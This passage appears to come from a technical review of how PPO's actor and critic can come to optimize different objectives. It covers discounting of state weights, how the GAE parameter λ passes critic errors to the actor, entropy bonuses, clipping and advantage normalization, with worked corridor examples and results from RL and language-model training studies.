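A third version, AuxPPO, has two policy outputs on top of shared layers. The output that controls the robot trains with weights of γᵗ, and the other trains with weights of 1 − γᵗ. Later states can therefore improve the shared features but have little direct effect on the robot's actions. AuxPPO beat DisPPO in all eight of those tasks and roughly matched ordinary PPO in five. Zhang and colleagues concluded that ordinary PPO gains mainly because later states help the actor learn useful features.

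Another experiment tested the opposite case by reversing the sign of the reward after γᵗ fell below 0.05. With γ = 0.95, this happened after 59 steps of an episode that could last 1,000. The later rewards had little effect on the discounted return, but they trained the actor to do the opposite of what had worked earlier. Ordinary PPO performed much worse than both other versions in 10 of the 12 tasks.

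The agents could observe the time step, so a single network could have learned one behaviour for before the reversal and another for after it, but learning from the many later states interfered with behaviour in the early ones. These experiments are good evidence that state weights affect what an actor learns, because DisPPO changes the weights in the actor's loss but not the reward or the critic's loss. The researchers measured returns but did not test which features the actors relied on.

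### When the mismatch does little harm

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch*, respond to the more alarming examples with guarantees. Their first result is that a tabular policy, which stores separate numbers for each state, converges to the best possible return even without γᵗ, provided that episodes can start in any state and the updates contain no sampling noise. Under these conditions, changing a state's weight affects how quickly the actor learns there, and learning without γᵗ can be faster or slower than with the exact update. This is consistent with Nota and Thomas's counterexample, which requires states to share a parameter.

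For policies that do share parameters, Wang and colleagues proved weaker results. The discounted and undiscounted state weights, each scaled to add up to 1, differ by at most a constant times 1 − γ, and the two update directions differ by at most another constant times 1 − γ. If the objective is also smooth and the steps are small enough, training repeatedly brings the policy to points where the squared length of the true gradient is at most about a constant times (1 − γ)². All these bounds approach 0 as γ approaches 1.

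The bound on the difference in state weights can be too loose to be useful when episodes are long. In episodic tasks, it is at least 2(1 − γ) times the average episode length. If episodes average 1,000 steps and γ is 0.99, the bound is at least 20, but two sets of weights can never differ by more than 2 on this measure. For episodes of this length, γ would have to exceed 0.999 for the bound to be informative. A small gradient also doesn't guarantee a good policy, because the gradient can be small at a poor one.

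Nota (2022), in *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods*, explains where the factor of 1 − γ comes from. The shortened update equals the gradient of the undiscounted return minus

(1 − γ) Σₛ V(s) ∇N(s),

where N(s) is the expected number of visits to state s after the first step. The update therefore leaves out part of the credit for steering the agent towards valuable states. Nota proved that if γ rises towards 1 quickly enough as the step size shrinks, the gradient of the undiscounted return goes to zero, as it would in ordinary gradient ascent.

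The harm can be small even when γ stays fixed. Pan, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Estimation Bias in Policy Gradients for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, analysed a task in which the agent must choose action a and then action b but cannot tell the two states apart, so its best policy is to choose each action half the time. The shortened update leads to a policy that earns 4γ/(1 + γ)² of the best return. This is 89% for γ = 0.5 and 99.7% for γ = 0.9, although Pan and colleagues call the policy much worse.

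The effects were larger in experiments on simulated control tasks. Plain gradient ascent did much worse without γᵗ in two of five environments. A smaller learning rate, a penalty on large policy changes, or an optimizer that adapts the step size for each parameter removed most of the damage. Many PPO implementations use such an optimizer, which may be one reason they work well without the factor. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in three small tasks with neural networks. The corrected and uncorrected agents generally learned more similarly as γ approached 1, and the uncorrected agents sometimes learned faster at lower values.

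### From state weights to proxies

Suppose the coin at the fork is on the right in one episode out of 100 and on the left in the rest, and the agent can see it from the corridor. An actor that always goes left still collects 99% of the available reward. A critic that ignores the coin's side predicts about 0.99 at the fork even in the rare episodes, when this actor earns nothing, and its predictions are also too high in all nine corridor cells.

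The rare episodes therefore correct the critic in ten states and the actor in one, and that one correction is weak if the actor rarely tries going right. This is a reason to expect the critic to learn where the coin is before the actor does, but it is an inference from the two formulas that none of the experiments above tested.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) measured a related effect on policies in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, which studied training where only a small share α of levels distinguishes a proxy from the true goal. They also proved that, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, training that stops within ε of the best average return can produce a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly in new levels if α is no larger than ε. The theorem does not show that this outcome is likely.

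They then trained agents in grid worlds, including a maze with cheese that was usually in one corner. Agents trained on a fixed mix of levels learned the proxy when informative levels were too rare. They trained other agents with methods that favour levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. These methods select informative levels more often as long as the agent pursues the proxy. They made goal misgeneralization less common but didn't always prevent it.

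How heavily training weights different situations can therefore affect which goal a policy learns. But these experiments changed the mix of whole levels, which would change the critic's training data as well as the actor's, and they tested only the policies. It is still an inference that an actor and critic learn different proxies because their losses weight the same states differently.

Researchers could use DisPPO to test whether the actor and critic learn different objectives. If the coin and the proxy called for different actions only late in each episode, restoring γᵗ would remove most of the correction from the actor's loss and leave the critic's loss unchanged. Researchers could then move the coin and compare where the actor went with the states the critic valued most.

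## How the GAE parameter λ passes the critic's errors to the actor

The advantage estimates that train the actor can depend mostly on the rewards the agent collected or mostly on the critic's predictions for the states the agent reached. If they depend on the predictions, a mistake by the critic can change which actions the actor learns to prefer. PPO and many related algorithms control this balance with a single number, λ.

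### A weighted sum of TD errors

The usual method is generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) introduced in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. It adds up the TD errors from the present step onwards and gives later ones less weight:

Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

With λ = 0, the advantage estimate is the first TD error, which uses one observed reward and relies on the critic's prediction for all later rewards. With λ = 1, the predictions for later states cancel, and the estimate is the observed return minus V(sₜ). For values in between, it is the λ-return minus V(sₜ).

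GAE gives little weight to TD errors more than about 1/(1 − γλ) steps ahead. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, that is about 17 steps, compared with about 100 for the discount factor alone. The advantage estimate can include an action's later effects only if the critic's predictions already reflect them.

### The part of the error that reaches the actor

If the critic predicts V(s) = V\*(s) + e(s), where V\*(s) is the true value under the current policy and e(s) is the critic's error, then this error adds γe(sₜ₊₁) − e(sₜ) to each TD error.

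When GAE adds up the TD errors, the error for each later state appears twice. The error for sₜ₊₁ enters the first TD error with weight γ and the second with weight −γλ, which leaves γ(1 − λ). The error for sₜ₊₂ enters with weights γλ × γ and −(γλ)², which leaves γ(1 − λ) × γλ. Continuing in this way gives

error in Âₜ = −e(sₜ) + γ(1 − λ) [e(sₜ₊₁) + γλ e(sₜ₊₂) + (γλ)² e(sₜ₊₃) + …]

The first term depends only on the state in which the agent acts, so it works as a baseline and cancels on average. The terms in brackets depend on where the agent goes next. If one action leads to states that the critic overvalues and another does not, the first action will look better than it is. At λ = 1 the factor 1 − λ is zero, so this effect disappears however bad the critic is.

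The table gives the weights for γ = 0.99. The last column assumes that the episode continues for a long time.

| λ | Weight of an error at the next state alone | Weight of an error shared by all later states |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.495 | 0.98 |
| 0.9 | 0.099 | 0.91 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Raising λ to 0.95 removes most of an isolated error but little of one that lasts many steps, because the small contributions from each step add up. A critic that relies on a proxy such as the end wall will probably overvalue a whole stretch of states near the wall, and this error still reaches the actor at the usual settings of λ.

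Even an error of the same size in every state can favour some actions, because an action that ends the episode picks up no error from later states. If the critic overvalues every state by 1 and λ = 0.95, an action that keeps the episode going for a long time gains about 0.83 in estimated advantage over one that ends it. A critic that undervalues every state favours actions that end the episode.

Schulman and colleagues describe the same effect in terms of reward shaping, with the critic's predictions as potentials. Later predictions cancel only if the algorithm discounts the TD errors by γ. GAE uses the steeper discount γλ, so part of each later prediction remains.

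The same weights appear in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which proves a bound on how far PPO's updates can stray from the true gradient. The critic's error enters the bound through the factor γ(1 − λ)[1 + γλ + (γλ)² + …], which is at most γ and falls to zero at λ = 1. Other terms remain at λ = 1. One arises because PPO reuses each batch while the policy changes, and the baseline term cancels exactly only for actions drawn from the current policy.

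The cancellation also requires that the critic has not yet learned from the current batch, so Schulman and colleagues computed the advantages before updating the critic. If the critic had already fitted the batch perfectly, every TD error would be zero and the actor would learn nothing.

### An overvalued end wall

Langosco and colleagues found a critic whose value estimates were high at the end wall and barely depended on the coin. The five-cell corridor shows how such a critic could mislead an actor if training continued after the coin moved.

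Suppose the critic has learned the values of the original corridor, where γ is 0.9, and its predictions depend only on nearness to the wall. It predicts 0.81 in cell 2, 0.9 in cell 3 and 1 in cell 4. The designers then move the coin to cell 1 and start the agent in cell 3. The agent keeps going in the direction of its first step, and the episode ends when it reaches either end. Stepping left from cell 3 now gives a return of 0.9, and stepping right gives a return of 0.

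| λ | Estimated advantage of left | Estimated advantage of right | Action that becomes more likely on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.171 | 0 | Right |
| 0.1 | −0.154 | −0.09 | Right |
| 0.5 | −0.086 | −0.45 | Left |
| 0.95 | −0.009 | −0.855 | Left |
| 1 | 0 | −0.9 | Left |

With λ = 0, neither estimate includes the coin, because the agent collects it only on the second step. The actor learns to move towards the state near the wall, because the critic's prediction is higher there. With λ = 1, the actor compares the returns the agent collected and learns to go left, although the critic's predictions are unchanged.

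The preference switches at a λ of about 0.16, which is low because the coin is only two steps away. If the coin and the wall were each 100 steps from the start, with γ = 0.99 and the same kind of critic, the preference would switch at about 0.989. An actor trained with the common setting of λ = 0.95 would then learn to walk to the wall, because the return the agent collected would have less than 1% of the weight in the estimate for its first step.

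These calculations hold the critic fixed, but in practice it would be learning too. In the short corridor, an agent that steps right soon finds that cell 4 is worth nothing. If one update halves the prediction for cell 4, going left looks better even with λ = 0. In the long corridor, with one-step targets, each walk to the wall extends the correction by only one cell. The actor keeps learning from the critic's error until the correction reaches the start.

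The critic's reliance on the wall can affect the actor through GAE only if it causes errors during training. In the original corridor, this reliance causes no errors, so GAE gives the actor no preference for the wall over the coin at any value of λ. If the actor heads for the wall after the coin has moved, it must have learned to do so in some other way.

The choice of λ matters more when a few training episodes separate the coin from the wall. In those episodes, an actor trained with a high λ learns from the reward it collects, even while the critic is still wrong. With a low λ, the high value the critic assigns to the wall can outweigh the reward and push the actor toward the wall. The actor should therefore be more likely to share the critic's proxy when λ is low than when it is high. This prediction follows from the formula, but the experiments described below did not test it. They measured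 rewards and test scores, not which goals the actors had learned.

### What bootstrapping gains

Developers rarely set λ to 1 in games and robotics because observed returns are noisy. The actor's gradient is also noisier than the critic's. *DNA* (2022) measured the noise in both in three Atari games, as the gradient's variance divided by the squared length of its average. At the end of training, this ratio was about 220 for the actor and 17.5 for the critic.

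Schulman and colleagues found that intermediate values of λ worked best in two tasks. An agent balancing a pole on a cart learned fastest with λ between 0.92 and 0.98, and for a simulated two-legged robot learning to run, the best values were between 0.96 and 0.99. One-step estimates, with λ = 0, led to excessive bias and poor performance. When the robot had to learn to stand up from the floor, however, λ = 0.96 and λ = 1 gave about the same results.

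The best λ may also change during training. In the simulated control tasks of *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (2017), smaller values gave faster progress at first and larger values gave better final performance. The paper's explanation is that a poor policy gains from any steady movement in roughly the right direction, while a good one needs an accurate gradient. Another possible reason is that differences in advantage between actions can shrink as the policy improves, so that even a modest error by the critic outweighs them.

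### Rewards at the end of a long answer

Language models are a harder case for GAE because a model solving a mathematics problem may write thousands of tokens before it receives a single reward for its final answer. Developers usually set γ to 1 in this setting, so the weight of that reward in a token's advantage is λ raised to the number of tokens that follow. With λ = 0.95 and 100 tokens to follow, that weight is about 0.006, so the advantage depends almost entirely on the critic's predictions.

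In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025), Yuan, Yue and colleagues studied a failure that seems to come from this dependence. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model using PPO with λ = 0.95. An automatic checker rewarded only the final answer, giving 1 if it was correct and −1 if it was incorrect. The model's responses nevertheless became much shorter soon after training began, and its scores fell.

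The critic started as a copy of a reward model trained to score finished answers. The critic gave lower scores to unfinished text, especially near the beginning. Yuan and colleagues found that the earliest tokens therefore received the largest positive advantages, and argued that this led to shorter answers.

The formula for the inherited error suggests that the change could come from the critic undervaluing all unfinished text. A token that continues the answer would then lead to more undervalued states, while a token that ends it would not, so stopping early would look better than it is. Positive advantages at the start of an answer do not fully explain the change, because any part of the advantage that is the same for every possible next token cancels on average.

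To correct the critic, Yuan and colleagues trained it on the observed rewards of a fixed model before the actor began to learn. The answers no longer collapsed in length, which is good evidence that the critic's errors, not the reward, had driven the actor towards short answers. Of these studies, this one comes closest to showing an actor acquire a preference from its critic.

The full method, Value-Calibrated PPO (VC-PPO), also uses separate values of λ for the actor and the critic. The critic trains with λ = 1, so its targets are observed rewards, while the actor uses a smaller value to reduce noise. The size of the critic's errors depends partly on its own λ, and the actor's λ affects how much of those errors reaches the actor.

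The main result is a rise from 5.6% to 49.0% on problems from the AIME mathematics contest, but the two runs had different limits on text length, about 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. With the shorter limit for both methods, the score still rose from 5.6% to 41.9%.

Yuan and colleagues then varied the actor's λ while keeping the critic's at 1. The AIME scores were 34.3% with λ = 0.9, 41.3% with 0.95, 41.9% with 0.99 and 29.4% with 1. Once the critic was reasonably accurate, some reliance on it seems to have helped more than it hurt. They also argue that an arbitrary critic adds no bias to the actor's update, but their equations show this only for the baseline. The critic's predictions for later states remain in the estimate and can bias it.

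Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, extended this method by adjusting the actor's λ to the length l of each answer:

λ = 1 − 1/(αl)

With α set to 0.05, λ is 0.998 for an answer of 10,000 tokens, so rewards substantially affect advantages up to about 500 tokens earlier. With λ = 0.95, that range would be only about 20 tokens.

The complete system, which combined seven changes, scored 60 on the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 5 for ordinary PPO. When the researchers removed the changes one at a time, the score fell to 45 without the length adjustment, to 33 without separate values of λ, and to 11 without the critic's initial training. The run without that training showed the same collapse that Yuan and colleagues had seen.

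Even with the adjustment, the actor's updates on early tokens still depended almost entirely on the critic's predictions. With α = 0.05, the final reward has a weight of about two billionths in the first token's advantage, whatever the length of the answer. This dependence may be why the critic's initial training mattered so much.

### Values of λ very close to 1

With long answers, small differences in λ can have large effects. In *LE CRITIQUE*, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) compared λ = 1 with λ = 0.999888 on a collection of reasoning puzzles, with answers of up to 8,192 tokens. They chose 0.999888 so that the final reward would keep about 40% of its weight in the first token's advantage. Averaged over two runs, this value led to clearly higher rewards than λ = 1. Several earlier experiments compared only 0.95 and 1, so they missed the values just below 1.

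Their main experiments used λ = 1 for both the actor and the critic, so the critic's errors could not bias the actor's average update, but a poor critic could still do harm by adding noise. In a Sudoku task, the model's reward was lower with an ordinary critic than with GRPO, which uses the average reward of several answers as its baseline. The reward was higher than with GRPO when the critic received the solved grid, which was hidden from the actor. The solution does not depend on the actor's choices, so a critic that uses it is still a valid baseline. Lower rewards with a bad critic therefore don't by themselves show that the actor has inherited the critic's preferences.

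*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) comes closer to isolating the error the actor inherits from the critic. Qi, Zhou and Lee trained a small language model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve at least some of the time, so a sound method should reach nearly 100% success. With a variant of PPO, training was stable at λ = 1 and unstable at λ = 0.99.

The critic in the unstable run predicted rewards below 0 and above 1, although every reward was either 0 or 1. When Qi and colleagues restricted its predictions to that range, training became stable at λ = 0.99 too. The actor's λ was the same in both runs, so the improvement must have come from the critic's predictions.

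A critic trained on targets that include its own predictions can look more accurate than it is. Qi and colleagues' critic soon appeared to explain almost all the variation in such targets, yet the actor's training remained unstable. They then trained the critic on observed rewards, which made the actor's training more stable and gave a more realistic measure of the critic's accuracy.

The actor's λ also affected performance on new problems. With λ fixed at 0.99, the model learned the training problems fastest, but its score on the 2025 AIME problems declined after an early peak. With λ = 1, it learned more slowly and the score did not decline. Adjusting λ to the length of the answer, with α = 0.4, gave the best compromise. The decline might have occurred because the actor learned something from the critic's errors that did not generalize, or because the model fitted a small training set too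 quickly. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

### Alignment and noise

A larger batch reduces noise but not consistent errors by the critic. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) based a theory of when critics help on this difference, and tested it in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models.

They describe each method with two numbers. Its alignment c is the cosine of the angle between its average update and the true policy gradient, so c = 1 means that the two point in exactly the same direction. Its noise scale ν is the variance of its updates relative to the squared length of the average update. For a batch of B episodes, the expected cosine between an update and the true gradient is approximately

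c / √(1 + ν/B).

As B grows, the square root approaches 1 and the cosine approaches c. More data cannot raise it any further.

For example, suppose a method without bootstrapping has c = 1 and ν = 4,000, and a method with bootstrapping has c = 0.8 and ν = 1,000. With 100 episodes per batch, the expected cosines are about 0.16 and 0.24, so the biased method gives better updates. With 10,000 episodes, they are about 0.85 and 0.76, so the unbiased method gives better updates.

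Wei and colleagues measured these quantities in two simulated control tasks. At many points in training, they used about two million episodes to calculate an accurate gradient, then compared the updates from GRPO and PPO with it. They set PPO's λ by the same length-based rule as *VAPO*, with α = 0.1 for heavy bootstrapping and 0.5 or 1.5 for lighter bootstrapping. In HalfCheetah, where a simulated robot learns to run, PPO's updates were always less well aligned with the accurate gradient than GRPO's after early training. PPO's updates were also less noisy in 66 of 90 comparisons. With heavy bootstrapping, alignment fell further as training went on.

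This is the most direct evidence that a critic's errors change the direction in which the actor learns. The formula also predicted the measured cosines well at smaller batch sizes, with a typical error of 0.003 in HalfCheetah and 0.015 in Pendulum, the simpler task.

The language-model results followed the pattern that the theory predicts. The table gives average scores, in percent, on five sets of mathematics problems.

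| Answers per batch | GRPO | PPO, heavy bootstrapping (α = 0.1) | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |

Every version of PPO did better than GRPO with four answers per batch, but with 4,096, PPO with heavy bootstrapping did worst and the versions with less bootstrapping matched GRPO. In a second experiment, language models carried out computer tasks through a command line, and the only PPO versions tested were those with less bootstrapping. They scored up to 5.9 points higher than GRPO with smaller batches, and all the methods did about equally well with the largest.

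Most of the critic's benefit in the control tasks did not depend on bootstrapping. PPO with λ = 1 scored within 0.004 of the version with α = 1.5 at every batch size, on a scale from 0 to 1. A critic can therefore help as a baseline even when the actor learns only from observed rewards.

Wei and colleagues tested their theory against measured gradients only in the control tasks, so it is less certain for language models. Alignment is also limited evidence about goals, because it measures how far an update turns away from the reward but not which outcome it turns towards. A critic whose scattered errors favour no particular outcome could lower alignment as much as one that consistently overvalues a proxy.

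## How entropy bonuses, clipping and advantage normalization change what the actor optimizes

Even with a perfectly accurate critic, PPO's actor would not follow the plain policy gradient. Developers often add a bonus for random behaviour to the actor's objective. PPO also limits how much each batch can change an action's probability, and most implementations rescale the advantages. None of these changes enters the critic's targets, so the critic still predicts discounted reward while the actor optimizes something slightly different.

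Entropy bonuses, clipping and advantage normalization can each change the optimum (the policy that training would settle on with unlimited data) or only the path that training takes towards it. The path can also affect the final policy, because real training stops after a limited time and an actor can get stuck on the way.

### How an entropy bonus trades reward for randomness

The entropy of a policy measures how random its choice is in a given state:

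H(π) = −Σₐ π(a) log π(a)

The entropy is 0 if the policy always picks the same action and about 0.69 if it picks between two actions with equal probability. The full PPO objective of Schulman and colleagues adds a bonus of β times the entropy to the actor's part and subtracts a multiple of the critic's squared error. The bonus discourages the actor from settling on one action before it has tried the others.

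Suppose there is only one state and its action values stay fixed. The actor then maximizes

Σₐ π(a) Q(a) + β H(π).

The probabilities must add up to 1, so at the maximum the derivative with respect to each π(a) has to equal the same constant. This gives Q(a) − β log π(a) − β = constant, and therefore

π(a) ∝ exp(Q(a)/β).

With two actions, the odds that the actor picks the better one are exp(action gap/β). In cell 3 of the corridor, the action gap is 0.171. With β = 0.1 the odds are e^1.71, or about 5.5 to 1, so the actor steps right about 85% of the time. It steps right practically always with β = 0.01, and only 54% of the time with β = 1.

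An entropy bonus therefore changes the optimal policy as long as β is above zero. The size of the change also depends on the number of actions. Suppose β = 0.1 and one action has a reward of 1 while all others have a reward of 0. With a single alternative, the optimal policy chooses the better action with probability above 99.99%. With 50,000 alternatives, a realistic vocabulary size for a language model, that probability falls to about 31%.

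The entropy bonus never reverses the ranking of two actions in a single state, but it can over several states, because an action's value depends on the mistakes the randomized policy will make later. Suppose one action earns 0.7 at once and another leads to three junctions in a row. At each junction, one of two actions is wrong and ends the episode with no reward. Passing all three earns 1, without discounting. With β = 0.5, the actor makes enough mistakes at the junctions to cut that route's average return to about 0.61, so it takes the immediate 0.7 slightly more often. An accurate critic would also predict 0.61 for the route, so it would agree with the actor even though the actor no longer favours the outcome that earns the most.

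### Critics that predict entropy as well

The soft actor-critic algorithm treats entropy as part of the reward. Its critic predicts future entropy bonuses along with future reward, so its actor learns to reach states where it can keep varying its actions. PPO's bonus counts only the entropy of the actor's action distribution in the current state.

The table compares PPO and soft actor-critic in the corridor, with β = 0.1 and a separate set of preferences for each cell. The PPO columns show the policy at which the actor's average update is zero once the action values have adjusted to the actor's mistakes. The soft actor-critic columns show the policy that maximizes reward and entropy together.

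| Cell | PPO: probability of stepping right | PPO: critic's prediction | Soft actor-critic: probability of stepping right | Soft actor-critic: critic's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 0.65 | 57% | 0.85 |
| 2 | 87% | 0.75 | 69% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 89% | 0.86 | 77% | 0.94 |
| 4 | 91% | 0.98 | 82% | 1.02 |

An agent that always steps right has values from 0.729 to 1. PPO's critic predicts lower values, and the difference is the reward the actor loses by staying random. No return in the corridor exceeds 1, but the soft critic predicts 1.02 beside the coin because its prediction includes entropy bonuses.

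The two kinds of agent can also prefer different outcomes. Suppose an agent that always has two actions available must choose between a coin worth 0.5 and an empty room where it can wander forever. Wandering at random earns about 0.69 in discounted entropy bonuses, or 0.62 when discounted back to the time of the choice. The soft actor-critic policy therefore enters the room about 78% of the time. A PPO actor with the same β takes the coin more than 99% of the time, and its critic correctly predicts a return of zero in the room.

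In soft actor-critic, the actor and critic have consistent objectives, but both include entropy as well as reward. PPO's critic estimates returns from reward alone, so there is a small built-in difference between what it estimates and what the actor optimizes.

### How entropy affects the path of learning

Developers often shrink β towards zero during training, which removes the bonus from the final objective. The bonus can still affect which policy the actor ends up with, as Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018) showed in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*. They placed an agent in the top left corner of a five-by-five grid with a larger reward in one corner and a smaller one in another. They calculated the policy gradient exactly from the environment's rules, so it contained no sampling noise or critic error.

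About a quarter of the random starting policies still ended at the smaller reward. With an entropy bonus that shrank during training, none did.

To find out why, the researchers moved the actor's parameters in random directions and measured how the objective changed. Around a policy that headed for the smaller reward, the objective was almost flat, and no direction they sampled improved it. The policies between this one and a good one were worse than both. With the entropy bonus, many directions from the same point increased the objective. The actor could then move away from the smaller reward and, as the bonus shrank, commit to the larger one.

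Ahmed and colleagues also trained simulated robots with different fixed amounts of randomness in their movements, then tested them with the randomness switched off. For Hopper and Walker, the more random policies ended with 2 to 8 times the reward of the least random one. For HalfCheetah, all the policies ended with similar rewards. Each setting had only five runs, and the researchers caution against fine distinctions, but the effect of entropy clearly depends on the environment.

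The grid experiment is more important here because some actors settled on a worse outcome without any critic error, as in the four-room experiment of Chung and colleagues. In the grid experiment, the starting policy alone determined which actors did so. An accurate critic would not have shown that a better outcome existed.

### When clipping stops an update

PPO makes several passes over each batch, so after the first update the actor is no longer the policy that collected the data. The algorithm keeps track of the change with a ratio for each sampled action:

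ρ = π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s)

PPO's clipped objective for that action is

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A),

where A is the advantage estimate and the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of that range. With the common setting of ε = 0.2, there are four cases:

| Advantage | Ratio | Effect of the sample on the action's probability |
|---|---|---|
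| Positive | 1.2 or less | Raises it |
| Positive | More than 1.2 | None, because the gradient is zero |
| Negative | 0.8 or more | Lowers it |
| Negative | Less than 0.8 | None, because the gradient is zero |

The minimum in the formula keeps the gradient nonzero when the policy has moved the wrong way. For example, if an action has a positive advantage but its ratio has fallen to 0.5, the gradient from that sample still raises the action's probability.

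The policy can move outside the clipping range. At the start of each batch, the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one is exactly 1, so clipping has no effect on the first step. A large enough step could raise an action's probability from 50% to 88%, a ratio of 1.76, and nothing would then pull the ratio back. Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, points out that the clipped objective is flat beyond the limit, so a policy far outside the range scores as well as one at its edge. Updates for other states can also move a ratio past the limit, because all states share the network's parameters.

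Clipping still prevents a lot of damage. Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 scored 0.82 on average. Without clipping or any other penalty on large changes, the average was −0.39, mainly because one robot did far worse than it had with random movements.

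In principle, clipping changes only the path the policy takes during training. A policy whose plain gradient is zero also has a zero gradient under the clipped objective, because every probability ratio is 1 when a new batch begins. Researchers have proved that some versions of PPO with clipping converge to an optimal policy, or at least to a point where the gradient is zero. These proofs assume conditions far more regular than those in real training runs.

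### Why clipping holds back rare actions

Clipping limits the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, not the difference between them, so it affects rare and common actions very differently. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a system for training language models to reason, gives an example with ε = 0.2. An action with a probability of 1% can rise to 1.2% before its gradient vanishes. For an action at 90%, the limit is 108%, so clipping never restricts its rise.

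An action would need 22 batches to go from 1% to 50% probability if only its own samples raised that probability and each batch raised it exactly to the clipping limit. Negative advantages for the alternatives can speed this up. But if the critic is accurate and the actor nearly always chooses one alternative, that alternative's advantage is close to zero and helps little.

*DAPO* reports that tokens whose probability increases were clipped had an average probability below 0.2. The model's answers were also becoming nearly identical early in training. Raising the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28, while leaving the lower limit at 0.8, kept the answers more varied. In a sequence of changes to a 32-billion-parameter model, this one raised the score on the 2024 AIME problems from 36 to 38. The gain is small, and the comparison doesn't show how much the higher limit would have helped on its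 own or in a different order.

*Learning on the Job* (2025) found a larger effect when training an 8-billion-parameter model on programming problems. With an upper limit of 1.2, the model's entropy fell steadily and it did poorly on test problems. When the limit was 1.28, the entropy no longer collapsed and the model did much better on the test problems.

### What clipping does when the reward is random

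Random rewards are a good way to isolate the effect of clipping. If a coin toss decides whether each answer earns a reward, no policy is better than any other, and the plain policy gradient is zero on average. Any consistent change in the actor must then come from the training method.

*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim et al., 2025) showed that the two clipping limits have opposite effects on entropy. The upper limit keeps rare tokens that happen to be rewarded from becoming much more likely, which lowers entropy. The lower limit keeps rare tokens that happen to go unrewarded from becoming much less likely, which raises entropy. With the usual limits of 0.8 and 1.2, the upper limit has the stronger effect, so entropy falls steadily when a model is trained on purely random rewards.

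The explanation depends on a policy that already strongly favors some choices. In one model that Park and colleagues examined, a single token had a probability of at least 70% at 88% of the positions in its answers before training. When they started from a randomly initialized network, whose choices were close to uniform, clipping had no such bias.

They also tested the limits with correct rewards. They made four copies of a model partway through training and gave each the same next update, with both limits, only the upper, only the lower, or neither. On its own, the upper limit lowered entropy by about three times as much as the lower limit raised it. Over whole training runs, removing the upper limit barely changed a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on mathematics problems (38.0% to 38.2%), but it raised the share of problems the model solved at least once in 32 attempts from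 53.5% to 58.5%. The upper limit had evidently made the model's answers less varied without making them more accurate.

Some language models get better at mathematics when they train on random rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way often improved without clipping and could get worse with it. This is evidence against other researchers' suggestion that clipping causes the improvement by favouring answers that the model already finds likely, which are often correct. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens in these runs, and Chen and colleagues calculated that the unclipped part of the objective was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

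Chen and colleagues confirmed that clipping lowered the model's entropy and that entropy rose without it. This casts doubt on Park and colleagues' suggestion that falling entropy explains the gains from random rewards, since Chen and colleagues saw gains while entropy was rising. However, removing clipping can make training unstable. Another model's accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in its first 100 steps without clipping, then dropped sharply when its gradients exploded around step 150.

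The random-reward experiments show that clipping can change the actor's policy even when the reward doesn't favor any change. Suppose an actor that follows a proxy has learned to step right 99% of the time, and training then adds episodes with the coin on the left. Clipping slows the increase in the probability of stepping left, but the critic's predictions can move towards their new targets without that limit, unless the implementation also clips the critic's loss. The critic could therefore learn about the new coin position many batches before the actor acts on it. This follows from the formulas, but none of these studies measured it.

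### Normalizing advantages over a batch

Many PPO implementations subtract the batch mean from each advantage estimate and divide the result by the batch standard deviation σ. They do this after computing the critic's targets, so the critic still predicts returns in their original units.

Subtracting the batch average works almost exactly like subtracting a baseline, except that the average includes the advantage of the action that the algorithm is updating. In a batch of N independent samples, this multiplies the expected update by 1 − 1/N, which makes no practical difference with thousands of samples. Steps from the same episode are not independent, so some further bias can remain.

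Dividing by σ multiplies every advantage in the batch by the same positive number. If the actor learns from advantages alone, this changes the length of the update but not its direction, so it affects only the path. With an entropy bonus it also changes the optimum. The combined update is then

(advantage term)/σ + β (entropy term) = (1/σ) [advantage term + βσ (entropy term)],

so the effective weight of the entropy bonus is βσ instead of β.

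Normalization is useful in practice because it keeps the balance between reward and entropy the same when rewards are rescaled. If the designers multiplied every reward in the corridor by 10, the gap in cell 3 would grow to 1.71, and without normalization a bonus with β = 0.1 would hardly affect the actor. With normalization, dividing by σ, which also grows tenfold, cancels the increase.

Advantage normalization makes the balance between reward and entropy depend on the rest of the batch. With β = 0.1 and σ = 5, the entropy bonus has an effective weight of 0.5, and an actor in cell 3 would settle on stepping right only 58% of the time. With σ = 0.1, the effective weight is 0.01, and the actor would almost always step right. Noisy returns in one part of a game can therefore make the actor more random in another.

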